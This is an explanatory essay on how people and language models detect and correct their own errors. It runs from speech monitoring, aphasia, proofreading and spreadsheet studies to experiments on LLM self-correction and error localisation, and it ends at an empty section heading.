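Levelt's perceptual loop theory holds that speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people's. Nozari quotes Levelt as saying that "controlling one's own speech is like attending to somebody else's talk". In an outer loop, speakers listen to the words they have said aloud. In an inner loop, they "listen" to the words they have prepared but not yet said. In both loops, they interpret the words and compare the meaning with the message they wanted to convey. The theory explains how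 speakers notice ambiguous or vague phrases as well as wrong words.

Nozari raises a difficulty for simpler comparators, which is that if the brain has the right word available as a standard, it is unclear why the speaker said a different one. Levelt's theory also avoids this difficulty, because its standard is the message, and the speaker may know the message perfectly well and still choose the wrong word for it.

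Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed a monitor that works without a standard. In their model, seeing a picture of a cat activates features such as "animal" and "meows", which activate the word "cat" and, to a lesser extent, related words such as "dog". After a fixed time, the model selects the most active word. The monitor measures conflict, which is 1 divided by the difference in activation between the two most active words. If "cat" has an activation of 0.9 and "dog" has 0.2, the difference is 0.7 and conflict is about 1.4. If "dog" has 0.55 and "cat" has 0.50, the speaker says "dog" and conflict is 20. The monitor treats conflict above some threshold as an error. The model then repeats the process for the sounds of the word.

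Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which can signal a likely fire without any information about what a fire is. The monitor misses errors made without hesitation because they produce as little conflict as correct answers. For example, if "dog" reaches 0.9 while "cat" stays at 0.2, conflict is again only 1.4, and the monitor doesn't signal an error.

Both theories allow that people catch some errors before speaking and can use comprehension to check what they say aloud. Levelt's theory predicts that the inner check depends on how well a person understands speech, while Nozari and colleagues predict that it depends on how well the person produces words. On their account, when the connections from meanings to words are weak, several words are about equally active even when the speaker picks the right one, so conflict no longer separates errors from correct answers.

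Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, can affect comprehension and production to different degrees, so studying people who have it can help test whether detecting one's own speech errors depends on comprehension. Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, found that how well patients detected their own errors correlated strongly with their production skills and not significantly with their comprehension. Among 29 patients, the estimated strength of the connections between meanings and words predicted how often each patient detected errors of meaning, but not how often they detected errors of sound. The strength of the connections between words and sounds predicted how often they detected errors of sound.

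Roelofs, who defends a version of the perceptual loop, has three replies. Another study did find a correlation with comprehension, in 48 patients. The loop also needs a working comparison process, so a patient could understand speech well and still monitor it badly. Finally, the patients in Nozari's study rejected or repaired words they had already said aloud, so they may have caught the errors by listening. These replies weaken the general argument from comprehension scores, but they don't explain why detection of each type of error should correlate with the strength of one particular part of the production system, which is the best evidence for the conflict account.

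Bilingual speakers provide another test. Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger, in *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, studied how often people repaired a word that had slipped out in the wrong language. Switching languages increases competition between words, so on the conflict account people should detect more of these errors just after a switch. Switching also makes comprehension harder, so on the perceptual loop account they should detect fewer. The researchers concluded that interference between the languages triggers error detection, which supports the conflict account.

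Aphasia can also affect finding and fixing errors separately. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz that Nozari cites, patients rejected a word without offering another for 38% of errors of meaning but only 8% of errors of sound. A comparator that held the right word could have supplied it. Another patient, trying to say "igloo", said it correctly and then went on trying to correct it.

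### When the intention comes back to mind

A comparator also can't work when the person isn't holding the intention in mind. Seconds or much longer may pass before the coffee drinker's attention returns and they notice the tea bag. Blavier and colleagues point out that people can suddenly realise, long after the event and with no obvious reminder, that they signed the wrong paper.

They therefore connect error detection with prospective memory, the ability to remember what one intends to do. Sellen and colleagues (1996) gave people tasks to remember over a week and an electronic badge to press whenever one of the tasks came to mind. These thoughts were more often prompted by something in the surroundings than unprompted. People also thought about a task less after an opportunity to do it than before. In other experiments, an intention became easier to bring to mind before people acted on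 it and harder afterwards.

According to research that Blavier and colleagues discuss, an intention stays active as long as the person feels that the task is unfinished, whether or not it really is. This is useful for getting through a list of tasks, but it works against finding errors. Someone who has signed the wrong paper without noticing feels that the job is done, so the intention they would need for comparison is less likely to come back to mind on its own. They would still recognise the error at once if a colleague asked which paper they had meant to sign.

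## Why writers overlook errors in their own text

A writer who meant "causal" can reread "casual" every day for a week and miss the error, even though comparing the word on the page with the one they meant would reveal it. People often say that such a writer is too close to the text, which can mean three different things.

### Three ways of being too close to a text

Writers may see what they expect instead of what is on the page. This writer knows that the sentence is about the causal role of speeding, takes in a few letters of the word and fills in the rest from memory. Familiarity may also lead a writer to skim the paragraph on the seventh reading and never look closely at the word. Or the writer may look at the word but assume the sentence is correct because it is easy to read.

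Skimming or filling in words gives a reader less evidence that a word is wrong, so it should lower their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell errors from correct text. A reader who takes ease of reading as a sign that the text is correct may get the evidence but need more of it before calling something an error. This higher criterion should lead them to find fewer errors and also to flag fewer correct words by mistake.

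| Explanation | The writer's own text after a delay | Another person's text, unseen | Another person's text, studied beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation replaces the page | Easier to proofread, but only once the writer has forgotten what they meant to write | Easier than one's own | Slightly harder than an unseen text, because the reader knows what to expect |
| Familiarity makes reading shallow | Easier, as familiarity fades | Easier than one's own | Harder than an unseen text, whoever wrote it |
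| Ease passes for correctness | Easier, as the text stops feeling easy | Easier than one's own, unless it reads very smoothly | Harder than an unseen text, because the reader objects less often |

If ease is the problem, a hard-to-read font should also help, even with an unfamiliar text.

### Studying a text helps people find its errors

Experiments have found that studying a text makes its errors easier to find, which contradicts the simple forms of all three explanations. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes a study by Levy (1983) in which people read correct versions of short passages several times and then proofread versions with errors. They found about 10% more errors than people who hadn't seen the passages before, and they worked faster.

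All of those errors were non-words, such as "ahout" for "about", so the readers might only have been scanning for odd combinations of letters. Levy and colleagues (1986) therefore tried real words that didn't fit, such as "sail" for "sale" and "unloved" for "loved". Having read the passage before still helped people find the errors, even though this requires some attention to meaning. Familiarity seems to have made them faster without making them pay less attention to meaning. One explanation is that they no longer had to work out what the passage was about, which left more attention for the words.

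People may read their own writing closely. In the study reported in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people each wrote an essay, then searched it and another participant's essay for a target letter. They missed the letter less often in their own essay. Searching for a letter is different from searching for an error, but someone who reads their own essay too shallowly to notice a wrong word should also miss more letters in it.

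### Students proofreading their own essays

The best-known evidence that writers are worse at proofreading their own text comes from Daneman and Stainton (1993). Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, each proofread one of three essays: their own, another student's that they had first read three times in a correct version, or another student's that they had never seen. The researchers had added errors to all the essays, such as "The best part of student like is socializing", and told the students so.

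Students who proofread their own essays found 20% fewer errors than students who proofread someone else's essay after studying it. The latter group found 7% more errors than students who were seeing the essay for the first time. Writers therefore found about 14% fewer errors in their own essays than other students found in an unfamiliar one.

Reading someone else's essay three times helped readers find its errors, so familiarity with a text doesn't always make its errors harder to see. Daneman and Stainton concluded that familiarity helps up to a point and then starts to hurt. They proposed that students who had just written an essay knew it so well that they stopped reading most of the words, using an occasional word as a reminder and filling in the rest from memory.

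A second experiment supported this account. Students proofread two weeks after writing, and this time they did as well on their own essays as on someone else's that they had studied. Authorship alone therefore can't have caused the earlier disadvantage. But the result doesn't show what faded over the two weeks. The students may have lost their memory of the wording, their memory of what they had meant to say, or the sense that the essay was easy to read.

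The explanation that writers are too familiar with their own text also has a weakness, because the first experiment did not measure familiarity. The students who proofread their own essays knew the text better than the others did, but they had also chosen the words. A better test would have people study a stranger's essay until they knew it as well as its author did, and then see whether they missed as many errors as the author.

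It is plausible that writers fill in words when they check their own text, because readers do so in ordinary reading. Burgoyne cites an estimate that proficient readers of English can skip up to a third of the words in a passage. In one study, readers looked directly at 83% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 38% of function words, such as "of" and "the". A writer who misses a wrong "of" may therefore not have looked directly at it.

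It is less obvious why people would read this way after hearing that the text contains errors. One suggestion is that they can't help it. Burgoyne compares them to chess experts, who are faster than novices at seeing whether a king is in check. When asked whether a particular piece is giving check, experts answer more slowly if a different piece is doing so. They seem to take in the whole position even when the task is to ignore most of it. Writers may likewise recall the next phrase whether or not they want to.

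### An effect that has not held up well

Researchers call the disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing the self-generation effect. Burgoyne and colleagues looked for it in two eye-tracking experiments. In the first, people found errors about as well in their own essays as in other people's. In the second, participants also studied their texts, which should have made their own essays even more familiar. They did slightly worse on their own essays, but the difference was not statistically significant.

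Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were a better predictor of how many errors people found. In one session of the first experiment, the correlation between proofreading and one such test was 0.45, so the test accounted for about a fifth of the variation in proofreading scores. Measures of reading comprehension, working memory, processing speed and how readily people settle for the first answer that comes to mind didn't predict performance. People who spent longer and looked at the text more often also found more errors, though this may be partly because stopping to mark an error takes time.

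Participants were more likely to miss a real word used wrongly than a misspelling, and more likely to miss a wrong function word than a wrong content word. This pattern fits the idea that people fill in what they expect, but it doesn't show that writers do so more than other readers.

The evidence that writers are bad at finding their own typos, known as the self-generation effect, is therefore weak. It comes mainly from one 1993 experiment with a 20-minute delay, and two later experiments didn't reliably find the effect. Those two don't rule out a small effect, or one that appears only under particular conditions.

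Daneman and Stainton's students were looking for inserted errors, so the experiment measured how well people find someone else's errors in a text they know. Errors that writers make themselves could be harder to find, because a word that someone else has put into a familiar sentence might stand out. Even a long delay won't help a writer who is wrong about what "enervating" means. Knowing what one meant may also matter more for unclear references, like those that Bartlett's schoolchildren missed in their own writing, than for typos, because a child who knows which boy "he" means has no reason to find the sentence unclear.

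### Waiting, reading aloud and changing the font

Writers often hear that they should put a draft aside before checking it. Daneman and Stainton's two experiments support this advice, since writers' disadvantage in finding their own errors was present after 20 minutes but gone after two weeks. The experiments don't show how long a writer needs to wait, though, and if the disadvantage is small or absent from the start, a delay can do little to reduce it. Waiting might still help in other ways, such as by letting a tired writer rest.

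The evidence for reading aloud is more direct. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner compared it with silent reading and with reading in Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to be hard to read. According to Nebel's *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, each text in Cushing and Bodner's second experiment contained one to five errors in grammar or word choice that a spelling and grammar checker would likely miss. People found far more of these errors when reading aloud than when reading silently or in the difficult font.

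Reading aloud may help because the reader has to say every word and so can't easily skip one. This would fit the explanations based on filling in and skimming. The difficult font didn't help, which is harder to explain if ease of reading hides errors, since the font should have made the text harder to read. The participants checked prepared passages, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading aloud helps people with their own drafts.

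The participants didn't notice that reading aloud had helped. Both before and after the task, they rated reading silently and reading aloud as equally good for proofreading. People don't know how many errors they have missed, so a poor method of checking can feel as thorough as a good one.

An unusual layout can even make proofreading worse. In *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces*, people proofread typewritten and typeset text about equally well, but did worse when the spacing between letters was irregular. They also marked more correct passages as wrong in the typewritten text. Apparently, the look of a page can make people object more readily without helping them find errors, like the suspicious checker in the earlier example. A writer who marks more problems after changing the font may have found more errors, or may just be marking more correct text as wrong.

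### When a wrong answer feels right

Ease may matter more for errors of judgement than for slips such as typos. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, most people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who can add could check the 10-cent answer in a few seconds, but many people don't.

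Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, explain this with the feeling of rightness, which is how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. To study it, researchers ask people to give the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline or while doing something else, and to rate how right it feels. People then have time to reconsider and answer again. They spend little time rethinking a first answer that feels right and rarely change it, but they think longer and change it more often when it feels less right.

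An answer that comes to mind quickly tends to feel right whether or not it is, so this feeling is an unreliable guide to what to check. Some of the evidence is correlational, and quick answers may differ from slow ones in other ways. But researchers have also varied the delay between a problem and a proposed solution, and this affects how confident people are in the solution.

According to Burgoyne, people who get puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem wrong rate them as easier than people who get them right do. This is reasonable from their point of view, because the answer came to them at once and they did no further work. It also means they have less sense that they should check their answer, even though it is wrong.

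If ease causes the problem, making the puzzle harder to read might make people think more carefully, but there is little sign that it does. In a famous experiment with 40 people, participants did better on misleading maths problems printed in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found no effect. The average scores were 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard font did slow people down slightly.

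This counts against the idea that any difficulty in reading makes people more critical. It doesn't refute the feeling-of-rightness explanation, because the ease that matters may be how readily an answer comes to mind, and "10 cents" comes to mind quickly in any font. Together with Cushing and Bodner's result, though, it leaves little reason to proofread in a hard-to-read typeface.

People can sometimes sense these errors. Ackerman and Thompson also describe a feeling of error, the sense that something has gone wrong, which is stronger on average after wrong answers than after right ones. People in those experiments could not change their answers, so it is unclear whether the feeling would have led them to think again. It is also unclear whether a feeling of error differs from a weak feeling of rightness.

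Sometimes people doubt an answer and give it anyway. Early in a problem, they usually answer only if they are confident, but as time passes they accept answers they are less sure of. Their confidence in a final answer can be as low as 20%, even when they are free to reply "I don't know". Writers may therefore have suspected some of the errors they leave in finished work.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

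If people accept their own reasoning too readily, they might judge it more critically if they didn't know it was theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in two experiments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. In one, 174 people gave quick answers to five logic problems, each with five options. They then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer. Finally, they saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant.

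For one problem, the answer and argument were the participant's own, but the researchers told participants that they had chosen a different answer. This substitute answer was correct if the participant's original answer was wrong, and a common wrong answer if the original was right. About 46% said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the main results cover the participants who did not.

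While writing their arguments, these people had changed 20% of their wrong answers to that problem and 24% of their right ones, so having to justify an answer didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When they thought their own arguments were someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers. In the other experiment, with 237 people, the figures were 66% and 41%.

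If we count each rejected answer as a flagged error, we can apply signal detection theory. Sensitivity, or how well people tell bad answers from good ones, rises from about zero when they defend their own answers to about 0.7 when they judge the same arguments as a stranger's. The criterion, or how reluctant they are to object, falls from about 0.8 to about −0.2. People therefore object much more readily, but the change in criterion alone can't explain why they also get better at telling when they should.

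Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that the people who missed the switch just weren't paying attention. Those who noticed it tended to be better at the problems. In the experiment with 174 people, 61% of those who had answered correctly noticed the switch, against 30% of those who had answered incorrectly, so the results may not apply to more careful reasoners. But inattention doesn't easily explain why people rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

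A more serious problem is that the trick made participants think both that the argument was a stranger's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues accept that disagreement matters, and point out that people also judge other people's arguments leniently when they agree with the conclusion. The trick also gave participants a second answer to compare with the first. For those who had been wrong, the second answer was right, which may have made the flaw in the argument easier to see.

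The experiment therefore shows that people can reject bad arguments they had accepted a few minutes earlier, but it doesn't show that attributing the arguments to someone else is enough to make them do so. To test that, researchers would have to present people's own arguments as a stranger's without changing the answer they believed they had given.

### Students checking their own spreadsheets

Errors in practical work can combine all these difficulties. In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 business students each did a simple task at home. They built a spreadsheet for a bid to construct a wall, working out the cost of labour and materials and adding a profit margin. They made only 30 errors in total, a rate of 1.7% based on the 25 cells in a model solution. But a single wrong cell can spoil the total. At that rate, a 25-cell spreadsheet has a 35% chance of containing at least one error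 (1 − 0.983²⁵), and 27 of the students' spreadsheets (38%) contained at least one.

Most of the students later got their spreadsheets back, along with 20 minutes of instruction on how to find errors. Panko didn't tell them whether their spreadsheets contained any. Of the 19 students who checked a faulty spreadsheet, only three (16%) corrected it. Twelve changed nothing, and the others made changes but still had a wrong answer. None of the students with a correct spreadsheet changed anything.

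These students behaved like very reluctant checkers, raising no false alarms but catching few errors. At most seven of the 19 (37%) acted on a suspicion, and three of those seven (43%) ended up with a correct spreadsheet. If these figures measure detection and correction, the two stages limited the students about equally. But the sample is very small, and some students may have suspected an error without knowing what to change.

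Panko compares this with experiments by Galletta and colleagues, in which accountants and business students missed about half of the errors in spreadsheets that other people had prepared. Experiments on inspecting computer programs give a similar figure. Panko's students did worse, perhaps partly because they were checking their own work. But the comparison is loose because Galletta's spreadsheets were well laid out and contained deliberately inserted errors, whereas the students' own were often hard to read and contained accidental ones. The figures also measure different things, since the 16% is a share of spreadsheets corrected and Galletta's figure is a share of errors found.

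In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) concludes from research on human error that people are unaware of most of their errors and overestimate their ability to find them.

The type of error may matter more than who made it. Of the 30 errors, 17 were omissions, and in 11 of those the student had overlooked that each crew consisted of two people. Such a spreadsheet can have no typos, and every formula can do what its author intended. Its total is also believable, because the labour cost is off by only a factor of two. The students could have fixed the error by doubling one number, but to find it they would have had to reread the problem.

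## What language models can find and what they can fix

In 2023, several groups of researchers reported that language models gave better answers to reasoning questions after reviewing and revising their first attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of these improvements depended on an answer key. The software used the key to select only wrong answers for revision, so the models never had to detect their own errors and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

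### Reviewing answers without an answer key

Huang and colleagues had a model review its own answers with and without an answer key. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then used its comments to answer again, for up to two rounds. Without the key, it also had to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer right | After two rounds, with the key | After two rounds, without the key |
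|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Because the answer key shows exactly which answers are wrong, the gains in the third column measure correction alone. GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its wrong maths answers and 57% of its wrong common-sense answers. The common-sense figure is less impressive than it looks, because those questions have five options, and two different random guesses among the remaining four would include the right one half the time.

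Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct, but the wording of the prompt also mattered. Llama 2's accuracy in maths fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. Some of the drop may therefore have come from prompts that made the models too ready to find fault with their own answers.

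### Locating the first mistake

These results show that unaided review failed, but not at which stage. Tyen and colleagues (2023; final version 2024) tested the stages separately. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 traces (step-by-step solutions) in which the first mistake is labeled. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the traces while sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, solving logic puzzles, doing arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets. For every task except the brackets, at least three people checked each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly though they had no special expertise.

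In one trace, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". At step 4 it listed credulity, phone, ponderosa and left out hypochlorite. It then put the missing word back and reached the right answer, but a checker still had to name step 4 as the mistake to score a point.

Tyen and colleagues used three methods to ask five models for the first mistake in a trace. In the simplest, the model read the whole trace and gave the number of the wrong step or said there was none. In the second, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn. In the third, which took the most computation, it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. GPT-4 did best overall, scoring 39.80%, 52.87% and 43.40% respectively, but its results varied widely between tasks. With the third method, it answered correctly for 91% of the object-tracking traces but only 10% of the logic-puzzle traces.

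Checking every step gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will pass only about 60% of flawless ten-step solutions (0.95¹⁰). Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is why models did worse on traces without mistakes when they judged each step separately.

These scores measure whether a model locates the error, a stricter test than detecting that there is one. A model that marks a wrong solution as wrong but identifies step 5 as the error instead of step 4 gets no credit. GPT-4 was somewhat better at judging whether the final answer was wrong. When it gave a verdict on each step, it scored 85 out of 100 on the word-sorting traces, on a measure that combines its performance on right and wrong answers. Calling every trace wrong would have scored 78.

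### Repairing a mistake from a known location

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues used the labels to find each of PaLM 2's mistakes. They deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 rewrite the step with the temperature setting raised to make its choice of tokens more random. PaLM 2 had up to eight tries to produce a step that differed from the original, and then finished the solution in the usual way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a step chosen at random.

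| Task | Wrong answers repaired from the true location | Repaired from a random location | PaLM 2's own location score, simplest method | Its location score, best of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 55.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 36.9% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 38.0% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
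| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 17.9% |

Using the true location instead of a random one doubled the average repair rate, from 14% to 28%. A random location sometimes works too, because choosing any step at or before the mistake can remove it. This gain is good evidence that PaLM 2 could have repaired more errors if it had been given their locations.

But PaLM 2 still failed to repair most of its wrong answers in every task. Tyen and colleagues concluded that models can't find reasoning errors but can correct them, which overstates how well they correct them. If locating errors is the bottleneck, a model should locate a smaller share of its errors than it can repair. PaLM 2 did so in four of the five tasks when asked in the simplest way. But with the best method of asking for each task, its location score roughly matched or exceeded its repair rate in every task except word sorting.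 The comparison is rough, since the location scores include some traces without mistakes and nobody would know the best method in advance. PaLM 2 also got only one new attempt at each solution, so it might have repaired more with several.

The procedure also differs from a colleague pointing out a typo, because PaLM 2 was never told that it had made a mistake. It tried again from the last correct step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes only the abilities a model needs to answer in the first place.

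Even when a mistake's location is known, trying to correct it can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. On the object-tracking task, the procedure corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise PaLM 2's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. At those rates, the procedure lowers accuracy when the starting accuracy is above about 87%. However, the 6.7% comes from three of 45 traces that had reached the right answer despite a mistake, and a model that is right 99% of the time might produce few such traces.

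Error locations can be useful even when some are wrong. In simulations that included some false locations, repairs outweighed losses in most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were right. GPT-4's best overall score for locating errors, 53%, was below that range.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four small open models solve maths problems and rate their confidence after every step. Theron analysed only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the model had some chance of fixing each error. At the step with the first error, the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%, about the same as at correct steps.

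Theron then cut off each solution just after the first error and added a remark, written as if by the model itself, that this step seemed to contain an error, without explaining what was wrong. This raised the share of solutions that ended with the right answer from 21% to 37% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 13% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 7% to 13% for Mistral 7B and from 3% to 43% for Phi-4. Phi-4 came closest to the writer who can fix a word at once when someone points to it, but its result rests on only 25 errors. None of the models repaired more than half of the errors, even when told where they were.

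False warnings lowered accuracy. Theron also set the confidence rating after a correct step to 10% and told the models to re-examine their work whenever the rating was low. Llama then reached the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 76% when the rating was 95%. Theron calculated that such warnings would help Llama only if at least 59% of them were true.

Samanta and colleagues had models locate their own errors. They tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They told each model only that its final answer was wrong. The model then named the first bad step and started again from the step before it, for up to ten rounds. This raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points.

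Some of that gain comes from repeated guessing, since the software marked each new answer right or wrong. Llama 3 8B rose from 21% to 67% on multiple-choice science questions but only from 9% to 25% on competition maths, where it had no list of options. Even so, the models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they went back far enough to remove the first error. Samanta and colleagues had no human labels for the first errors, so they relied on a consensus of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases.

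The models located errors better when they had written their reasoning as separate thoughts, one per paragraph. They went back far enough 66% of the time, compared with 48% when the same reasoning was a single block of text. Much of this difference may come from how the models had to report the error's location. With a single block, they had to quote the faulty passage word for word, and 27% of those attempts failed, compared with fewer than 1% when they only had to give a number. Where both methods produced a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late 25% of the time with separate thoughts and 30% with a single block.

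Without outside help, the models first had to decide whether their answers were wrong. They varied greatly at this:

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 3B | 77% | 57% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 8% | 2.6 | 0.1 |

Qwen seems to miss its errors and Llama seems to notice them, but the two are equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-OSS is much better. With the most effective version of the method, its accuracy rose by 22 points without outside help, while no Llama or Qwen model gained more than 4. This is strong evidence that at least one language model can correct its own reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding errors. The researchers had GPT-OSS write its first answers without its usual hidden reasoning, in about 530 tokens on average,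 and it then used about 10,000 tokens to check each one. It may have done better partly because it thought for longer.

### When knowing the location hardly helps

An older model, GPT-4o mini, gained much less from knowing where its errors were. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a detector's marks on the suspect passages raised the share of wrong maths answers the model repaired only from 16.9% to 19.9%. Perfect marks would have added little more. When the researchers marked the errors that two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, had identified, the share was still only 20.3%.

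These figures cover up to three tries. On the first try, marking the true errors raised the repair rate from 8.5% to 14.4%, so knowing the location helped the model succeed sooner. By the third try, it repaired almost as many without the marks. For this model and these problems, the main difficulty was fixing errors rather than finding them.

GPT-4o mini did better when it started afresh. It attempted each of the same problems ten more times without seeing its earlier solution. Its most common answer was right for 25.8% of the problems, and at least one of the ten answers was right for 56.4%. So the model could solve many of the problems it had failed to correct, though it had ten tries rather than three. Huang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. When copies of the model criticised one another's answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question, whereas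 a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Li gives the most direct evidence against the idea that better detection leads to better correction. In the experiment described earlier, Claude 3 Haiku flagged far fewer of its errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo did but repaired a similar share. A third model, DeepSeek, flagged 57% of its errors but repaired only 17%, a smaller share than either of the others. Three models are too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated. A better test would compare how often each model repaired the errors it had flagged with how often it repaired those it had missed.

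Li also asked the models to locate their errors and then gave them these locations as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5 Turbo repaired 26 of its 168 errors, down from 45, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 19 of 148, down from 43. DeepSeek repaired 8 of 30, up from 5, although Li describes the hints as harmful to all three models in the summary. Nobody checked the hints, and a wrong one could easily do harm by sending a model to a correct step and leaving the real error in place. The experiment therefore shows the danger of relying on a model that locates errors poorly, and it doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who used true locations.

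DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models, and Li suggests that its repair rate was low because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more slips in calculation. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's total and 22% of DeepSeek's. Li's explanation is plausible, since a model that gets 94% of problems right will mostly fail on the hard ones. But the models classified their own errors, and with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%.

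### How well current models locate errors

In 2025, good models still had trouble locating errors even when given the correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar tested six models in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, using 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to harder problems. Seeing a correct solution raised GPT-4o's score from 54% to 64% on the easier problems and from 39% to 44% on the harder ones. The largest Llama 3.1 model's score on the harder problems rose from 24% to 40%. Choosing a step at random would have scored 18% on the easier problems and 10% on the harder ones.

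Correct solutions helped less than one might expect because they often followed a different method from the student's. The researchers had each model first rewrite the correct solution to follow the student's steps as closely as possible. This raised Llama's score on the harder problems to 48% and GPT-4o's to 49%. It backfired with a version of Qwen2.5 trained for maths, which often copied the student's error into the rewritten solution and then made up later steps to reach the right answer. Qwen could solve the same problems on its own, so it didn't lack the knowledge.

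More recent models are much better at finding errors in a worked solution. Theron needed a reliable way to label errors and tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 maths solutions from ProcessBench. This benchmark tests whether a checker can locate the earliest error and recognise correct work (*GPRM*, 2026). Opus 5.5 identified the exact step in 85 of 100 wrong solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones. It had the correct solution to hand, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on a problem it couldn't solve. But GPT-4o also had the correct solution in the 2025 experiment, and the improvement is large even allowing for the different problems.

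Open models that locate more errors have sometimes also raised more false alarms. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that, on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5 32B located 46% of errors and accepted 98% of correct solutions, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 located 81% of errors but accepted only 79% of correct solutions. If 950 of every 1,000 such solutions were correct, DeepSeek would locate the error in about 40 of the 50 incorrect ones but would also object to about 197 correct ones.

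### The errors that models miss most

Models, like people, have particular trouble noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) altered explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Among readers, 39% noticed an omission, 69% a contradiction and 66% an invented detail. About 16% reported an error where there was none.

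Six models that could read images showed the same pattern. They detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. The six included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problem isn't limited to old or small models. Even when the researchers ran the test five times on each of 50 explanations with omissions, the checker noticed only 42% of the omissions in any of the five runs.

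The wording of the question strongly affected how many omissions a model caught. It caught 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of the kinds of error to look for. It objected to 20% of sound explanations in both cases, so its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, the model caught 90% but objected to half of the sound explanations. It objected more often than with the list but was no better at telling good explanations from bad. A model may therefore be able to recognise an omission but not look for one unless prompted, much as a person may need a reminder to notice a forgotten step.

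What counts as an omission is also less clear than what counts as a contradiction. A reader may accept an explanation with a missing step because the step seems too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found omissions in 56% to 68% of model-written explanations to which they had added no errors, but GPT-5.2 made those judgements, and people checked only some of them.

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a student had misread the question, models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. The calculations after a misreading can all be correct, so nothing may look wrong until the numbers stop making sense. For calculation slips, the models were as likely to guess too early as too late.

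### When checking is easier than solving

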